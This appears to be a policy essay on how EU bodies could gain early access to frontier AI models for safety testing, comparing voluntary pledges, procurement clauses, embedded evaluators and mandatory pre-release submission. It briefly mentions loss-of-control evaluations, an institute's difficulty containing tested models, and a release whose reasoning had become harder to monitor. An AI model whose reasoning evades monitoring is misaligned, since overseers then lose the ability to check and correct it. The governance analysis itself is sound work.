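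The British figure is old and counts only technical researchers, so the institute probably has more staff than that now. UK AISI's cyber tests alone include 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, in addition to the simulated networks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

ENISA and the AI Office could save time by using UK AISI's free software, including Inspect, its platform for running tests. They would still need their own tasks, because UK AISI keeps many of its cyber tasks private. Even if ENISA's cyber tests were excellent, it could tell the Commission little about biological weapons or loss of control. For those risks, the AI Office would have to hire experts or rely on the companies' evaluators.

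Even an experienced institute can struggle to contain the models it tests. On 1 October, UK AISI described the security changes it had made to its tests and the work it still had to do. A less experienced body given a model without safeguards runs the same risk of an accident.

New tests can also become outdated within months. UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy cybersecurity test, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. ENISA and the AI Office would need enough staff to build the next test while still running the current one.

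## What could make early access more dependable

More staff would help ENISA and the AI Office only if developers keep sending them models. A developer can decline, change the terms from one version to the next, or come under pressure from its own government. The ways to make access more dependable differ mainly in who can still refuse it.

| Route | Who proposes it | New law needed? | Who can still refuse |
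|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies as external evaluators under the Code of Practice | The Commission, from 2027 | No | The developer, which picks its evaluators |
| EU guidance on structured access, with a testing platform | The Commission and ENISA | No | The developer |
| Joint tests with allied governments | Researchers; the UK and US have tried it | No | The developer and the US government |
| Access terms in public contracts | The Commission is exploring joint purchases, without testing terms | No | A developer that can do without the contract |
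| Evaluators inside laboratories | Anthropic and OpenAI for third parties, Hungary for an EU team | Only if compulsory | The developer, while the scheme is voluntary |
| A duty to submit models before release | Anthropic's chief executive, for the US; some researchers | Yes | A developer that stays out of the market |

### Public testers under the Code of Practice

Signatories of the Code need outside evaluators for most new frontier models, and a public body could serve as one. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides for an EU evaluation capacity in 2027, which must cover cybersecurity and could also cover other risks, such as those from biotechnology. It would test models and their safeguards for developers that need an external evaluation. The Commission's reason for the plan is that most of the leading organisations that test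 models before release are outside the EU.

If a developer planned to launch a model on 1 October and followed the Code's example of 20 business days, the new European testing body would get the model by 3 September, four weeks before any customer. The AI Office might still not see the test results until launch day, when the Model Report is due, unless the developer let the testers share them earlier.

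The AI Office is already paying for expertise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the research organisation FAR.AI will supply it with threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models for these risks. But a contract with the Commission does not oblige developers to hand over unreleased models, so FAR.AI's early access would still depend on the companies.

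A company that expects poor results from a strict evaluator can hire a lenient one. The Commission plans to propose criteria for evaluators under the Code, which should exclude the weakest ones. But the criteria don't make any company choose the EU's body, which will start without the track record that UK AISI has.

### The access blueprint and the testing platform

The Commission and ENISA are also due to finish two projects by the end of 2026, but neither will supply the EU with models.

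The first is a blueprint for structured access, a guidance document on how developers can give European organisations access to models that are good at hacking. It will set out security conditions and criteria for EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers. It should also encourage developers to tell the EU early about planned restricted releases. If Anthropic had given such notice in the spring of 2026, ENISA could have applied for access to Mythos Preview before the launch instead of weeks after it. But the blueprint "will not introduce new obligations for providers", so Anthropic could still have given the same answer.

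The second project is a secure testing platform, which ENISA will run with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. Participants will use their own access keys and tools and pay their own costs. ENISA will decide who may take part and will combine the results. The platform will include simulated networks, preferably ones that industry already has and is willing to share.

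A power company with access to Mythos could use the platform to let the model look for flaws in a copy of its control systems, without endangering the real ones. The company would have to get that access separately, because the platform supplies the simulation but not the model. The Commission also states that the platform is for testing how AI can strengthen cyber defences, not for checking whether models comply with the AI Act.

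The platform may still help a little with early access. ENISA will see how different models perform in realistic settings, and can show developers that Europe has a safe place to run them. The blueprint should also set out what the EU will do if a developer or a foreign government cuts off access, as the US did in June. Such a plan is a sensible precaution, although it cannot replace the missing model.

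### Joint tests with allies

If the US, the UK and the EU each test a model for 20 business days, one after another, the developer has to supply it 12 weeks before launch, compared with four weeks if they test at the same time. A joint test also spares the developer from explaining its model and safeguards three times.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes building on the international network of AI safety institutes, of which he considers the EU's AI Office a member. He thinks the network could eventually grow into an international agency that harmonises national rules and monitors compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. According to Uuk, an open letter in November asked EU leaders to back a related Canadian idea, an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

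None of this requires a new law, but it does require the US government's goodwill. In September it wanted to test new models before its closest ally did, and a joint test would remove that head start. A possible compromise would let the Americans begin a week or two early and have the others join them. That would shorten the 12 weeks to five or six.

Allies can also share results without sharing the model. If UK AISI sent the AI Office a confidential report before a launch, EU officials would learn of any dangerous capability it had found while the developer could still respond. The developer would have to agree to this in its contract with UK AISI. It might well prefer this to giving a second institution a copy of the model without safeguards. However, the AI Office would then depend on tests it did not design.

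### Access terms in public contracts

The European Commission says it will explore joint procurement with member states when they need timely access to frontier models. The Commission has in mind buying the right to use the models, but a buyer can also ask for the right to test them.

Suppose the Commission and ten governments sign a three-year contract for a model for their staff to use. The contract could require the supplier to give ENISA every new version, with the classifiers off, 20 business days before the buyers receive it, and to pay a penalty for each day of delay. A court could enforce these terms, unlike most of the memoranda between developers and testing institutes.

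EU procurement law requires contract terms to relate to what the buyer is purchasing. A test of the version that officials are about to use easily meets this requirement, but a test of a model that the supplier never intends to sell them does not. The clause would therefore suit products in general release, such as Fable or OpenAI's main models, much better than the restricted Mythos line.

A large developer might also give up a single public contract rather than accept the clause. The clause becomes harder to refuse if hospitals, banks and national agencies copy it into their own contracts, but that could take years.

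### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Under all these routes, each test is a separate event before a launch. An evaluator who works inside the company can follow a model through training and internal use, without having to request access again for every version.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to such embedded evaluators on 12 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that the pledge gives outside teams desks, badges, company laptops and permissions close to those of the company's own risk staff, and lets them publish what they find. OpenAI pledged to match this. By the end of November, Anthropic was working with evaluators who had access inside the company, according to the Greek site InfoCom.

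Constantin argues that much of what Amodei describes has been binding in the EU since August 2025. That is fair for testing and incident reports, but less so for outside evaluators, because Article 55 does not require a company to give them access, let alone the same permissions as an employee.

The pledges concern third parties and do not oblige them to inform a government. In a discussion paper in October, Hungary proposed a public version, a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who could take part during development and testing, assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a dangerous model (444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026)). Newsbomb reports that the paper would require independent evaluators in the laboratories.

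EU experts could already work in an AI company's office if the company invited them. Hungary's full proposal needs a new law, because the AI Act allows the Commission to restrict a model's availability on the market but does not let a team of experts halt its development. The EU also cannot force a company to admit its officials to an office in San Francisco, and can only make their presence a condition for selling in Europe.

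A company can withdraw access that it gives voluntarily. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic made its pledge only days after it had left UK AISI without access to Mythos 5.1. Evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff may also come to adopt the developer's views. Letting evaluators publish freely reduces both problems, because outsiders would notice if the reports stopped or became bland.

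Amodei and the Hungarian minister Zoltán Tanács agree that pledges are not enough. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators, with bank supervision as a possible model, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). He argues that one company breaking its word can undo a voluntary scheme.

### A duty to submit models before release

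To make companies submit models before release, the EU would have to change the AI Act in at least two ways. Article 55 would need a deadline, for instance that companies must give the AI Office a model 30 days before any customer in the EU receives it. Article 2(8) would need an exception, because its exclusion for testing would otherwise cover the model during those 30 days. The amendment should also settle whether a preview for selected partners counts as a release. If previews did not count, a company could supply 200 organisations before having to submit the model.

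The most detailed proposals are American. In June, Amodei called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also called for a government agency with the power to block models (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Unlike the EU's presumption, they would exempt small companies that pass the computing threshold.

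His outline of 30 November goes further, adding risk assessments for models that a company uses only internally and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to help develop its successors, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. State agencies or licensed private firms would do the testing. A government could therefore be able to block a model that only a private firm had tested.

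How well such a duty works depends largely on what happens when the testers miss their deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a US framework in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but cannot block the release, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses the deadline. The rule then ensures an evaluation before release only if CAISI has enough staff to finish on time.

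A rough calculation shows how much staff that takes. If five developers each submit four models a year, and each test occupies a team for 20 business days, the tests need

5 × 4 × 20 = 400 team days a year.

Models arrive at uneven intervals. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began supplying GPT-6 Astra two days later. A team works about 220 days a year, so two teams could only just keep up even if the models were evenly spaced.

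A fixed testing period with one extension, for which the testers must give reasons, seems the best compromise. If developers had to wait for however long the test took, a shortage of testers would delay products and create pressure to scrap the rule. According to Belfield, the regulator could respond to a bad result by asking for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before it authorises the release.

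The power to block a model can also be weak in practice. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says a leaked draft bill from the company seems to create "an enormously high bar" for the government to stop a model while overriding significant parts of state law, a criticism Zvi Mowshowitz relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Critics quoted by Common Dreams say Amodei's November outline would not prevent the most dangerous advances, and Congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI that humans cannot control.

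### China's filing system and Illinois' audits

China already checks AI services before the public can use them. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service is open to the Chinese public and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company submits documents and the results of its own tests, and officials can prompt the model themselves. Hundreds of services have gone through this procedure, so a state can run compulsory checks on a large scale without halting its AI industry.

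The Chinese system would be a poor template for addressing the problem that Mythos raised, though. Officials mostly look for forbidden content, especially political, and a chatbot can pass such a test whether or not it can break into a company network. The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering a service to the public in China, so a model released only to a few industrial partners could fall outside them. The check also gives the authorities control over what citizens can read, which no European government could lawfully copy.

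Illinois will require audits from 2028. An auditor typically checks whether a company has followed its safety rules and described its tests honestly. This can expose a developer that skips or misreports tests, which a short government test might miss. But an auditor can work from records without running the model, and an audit does not have to come before a launch. Illinois will therefore learn more about how developers behave over the year, but officials who want to know what a model can do before its release will still have to ask for access.

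### Whether companies would withhold their models

A developer that dislikes a European duty can launch elsewhere first. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines how often this has happened across 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared availability in the EU and the UK with availability in the US, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each gap. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

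That is roughly 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. The study counts 68 cases in total, apparently counting a model twice if it came late to both places. The researchers tentatively name regulation as the main cause in 56 cases, or 82%. Most of those 56 involve data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video had more trouble than text models.

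Companies do hold products back because of European rules, but they have rarely done so with their best ones. The UK never had to wait for the model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results. The EU waited once, when Claude 3 Opus reached web users there 71 days late, although developers could use it through the programming interface from the first day. About 26% of Meta's releases were late or missing in the EU, which raises the average considerably. Delays have also become less common, and the researchers found none among models released publicly in the first five months of 2026.

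GovAI's study cannot show how companies would react to compulsory testing, because neither the EU nor the UK required it. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for these models. The reasons for delays are also uncertain, since a company short of computing power may prefer to blame a regulator in public. Because the study uses the US for comparison, it would record no delay if a company postponed its launch everywhere to finish a European test.

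If a test takes 20 business days, the developer would probably either delay the worldwide launch by four weeks or launch in Europe four weeks after the United States. A later European launch would annoy European customers, but it is a much smaller loss than never getting the model. The delay would be most harmful for models with strong hacking skills, because criminals who use them abroad can attack European companies from the first day, while those companies wait for the test to end.

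The same study suggests that US national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. That fits what happened to Mythos, since a European duty to submit models would not have helped against an American order to switch them off.

### How much bargaining power the EU has

The EU can fine a developer or bar it from the European market, according to an AP report carried by KIRO 7, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Yet it spent weeks petitioning a private company over Mythos, and *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the EU cannot shape an industry in which it has to wait for access. CEPS considers the existing law mostly sufficient and wants the AI Office to be able to test models' hacking skills itself. The Commission said in a parliamentary reply, reported by Agence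 Europe, that over 40 people worked in the Office's AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds.

The threat of losing access to the European market is strong leverage over a company that sells a general product to millions of Europeans, but it has almost no force when the company doesn't want to sell the model in Europe, as with Mythos 5.1. Excluding a developer would also hurt its European customers. Experts the AI Office consulted called models below the frontier an imperfect substitute for the leading ones, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*.

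The EU could use its power over current models to get access to future ones. If it opens proceedings over a model that is already on the market, the developer could settle them with a binding commitment under Article 93 to give EU testers each new frontier model four weeks before any release. The Commission would have to show how this reduces a systemic risk, which should not be difficult after the incidents of July. This may be the quickest way to make voluntary access mandatory without new legislation, though it would bind only developers that settled proceedings this way.

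Washington would probably see such a deal as another European attack on American companies. At a G20 meeting in early September, the Trump administration urged other countries to avoid Europe's approach to AI rules. Virkkunen replied that the two sides often end up addressing the same safety concerns (Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026)). The politics may be shifting now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress in November's elections. The EU then renewed its push for a global pact, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening for talks with Congress but expected them to take time.

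In a letter before an EU summit on AI, Finland and Estonia called for an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and for investment in European frontier models as a basis for influence (Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*). Testing capacity would cost far less and could be ready sooner. A European model that matched the best American ones would give the EU a real alternative, but it can't be relied on for next year's access.

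### The security risk of more testers

The risk of a leak grows with the number of testers. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, independently of the others. With five testers, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%. With one in each of the EU's 27 member states, it is

1 − 0.99^27 ≈ 0.24, or 24%.

The 1% is invented, but the calculation gives a good reason for having one strong EU tester instead of 27 national ones.

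A country's reputation for security also matters. Tanács told journalists in September that his government expected difficult talks with American developers, because foreigners believed Russian secret services had moved freely through Hungarian systems for 16 years (Qubit's *Lehet, hogy jobbat tenne az emberiségnek, ha lassítanánk a szuperintelligenciáért folyó versenyt* (2026)). A developer might be as suspicious of an EU team with a Hungarian member, however unfair that would be to the person. Hungary's own paper asks for evaluators whom the authorities have already vetted and given security clearance.

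Testers can also use the model on the company's own systems. An evaluator who works on a company laptop in the company's building takes no copy of the model home, and a controlled interface gives some of the same protection remotely. But both arrangements make it easier for the company to watch the testers and learn their test questions. For most tests of hacking skills, using a separate, well-guarded computer that the public tester controls is probably worth the additional risk.

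Developers have security weaknesses of their own. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, so none could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Companies may have improved their security since then, but one careful government tester is still unlikely to be the weakest point.

### When a test looks like approval

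A company that has given its model to a government institute will want to say so. Customers may then assume that the government considers the model safe, even if the testers looked only at hacking, used an earlier version or found serious problems. Amodei's comparison with aircraft inspections encourages this assumption, because passengers are right to think a certified plane is safe.

The Commission has tried to prevent its tests from being mistaken for legal approval by specifying that its planned evaluation capacity will not certify that a model complies with the law. As a condition of testing, it could also require developers to give the model version, the risks covered and the state of the safeguards whenever they quote the results. A company advertising a good result would then have to disclose the test's limits.

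A legal duty makes the problem worse, because a regulator that could have stopped a release and did not will share the blame if something goes wrong. Officials may become too cautious, and companies may argue in court that the state had cleared their product. InfoCom reports that Amodei's outline addresses that argument by leaving companies liable for harm even when they have met every requirement. European legislators could adopt the same rule.

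Even a perfect test would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Martino Lena gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released although its reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI judged that the model's underlying behaviour was a sufficient safeguard. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that companies have to explain them in a comparable form. The AI Office could then publish its testers' findings and leave the developer to defend the decision to release.
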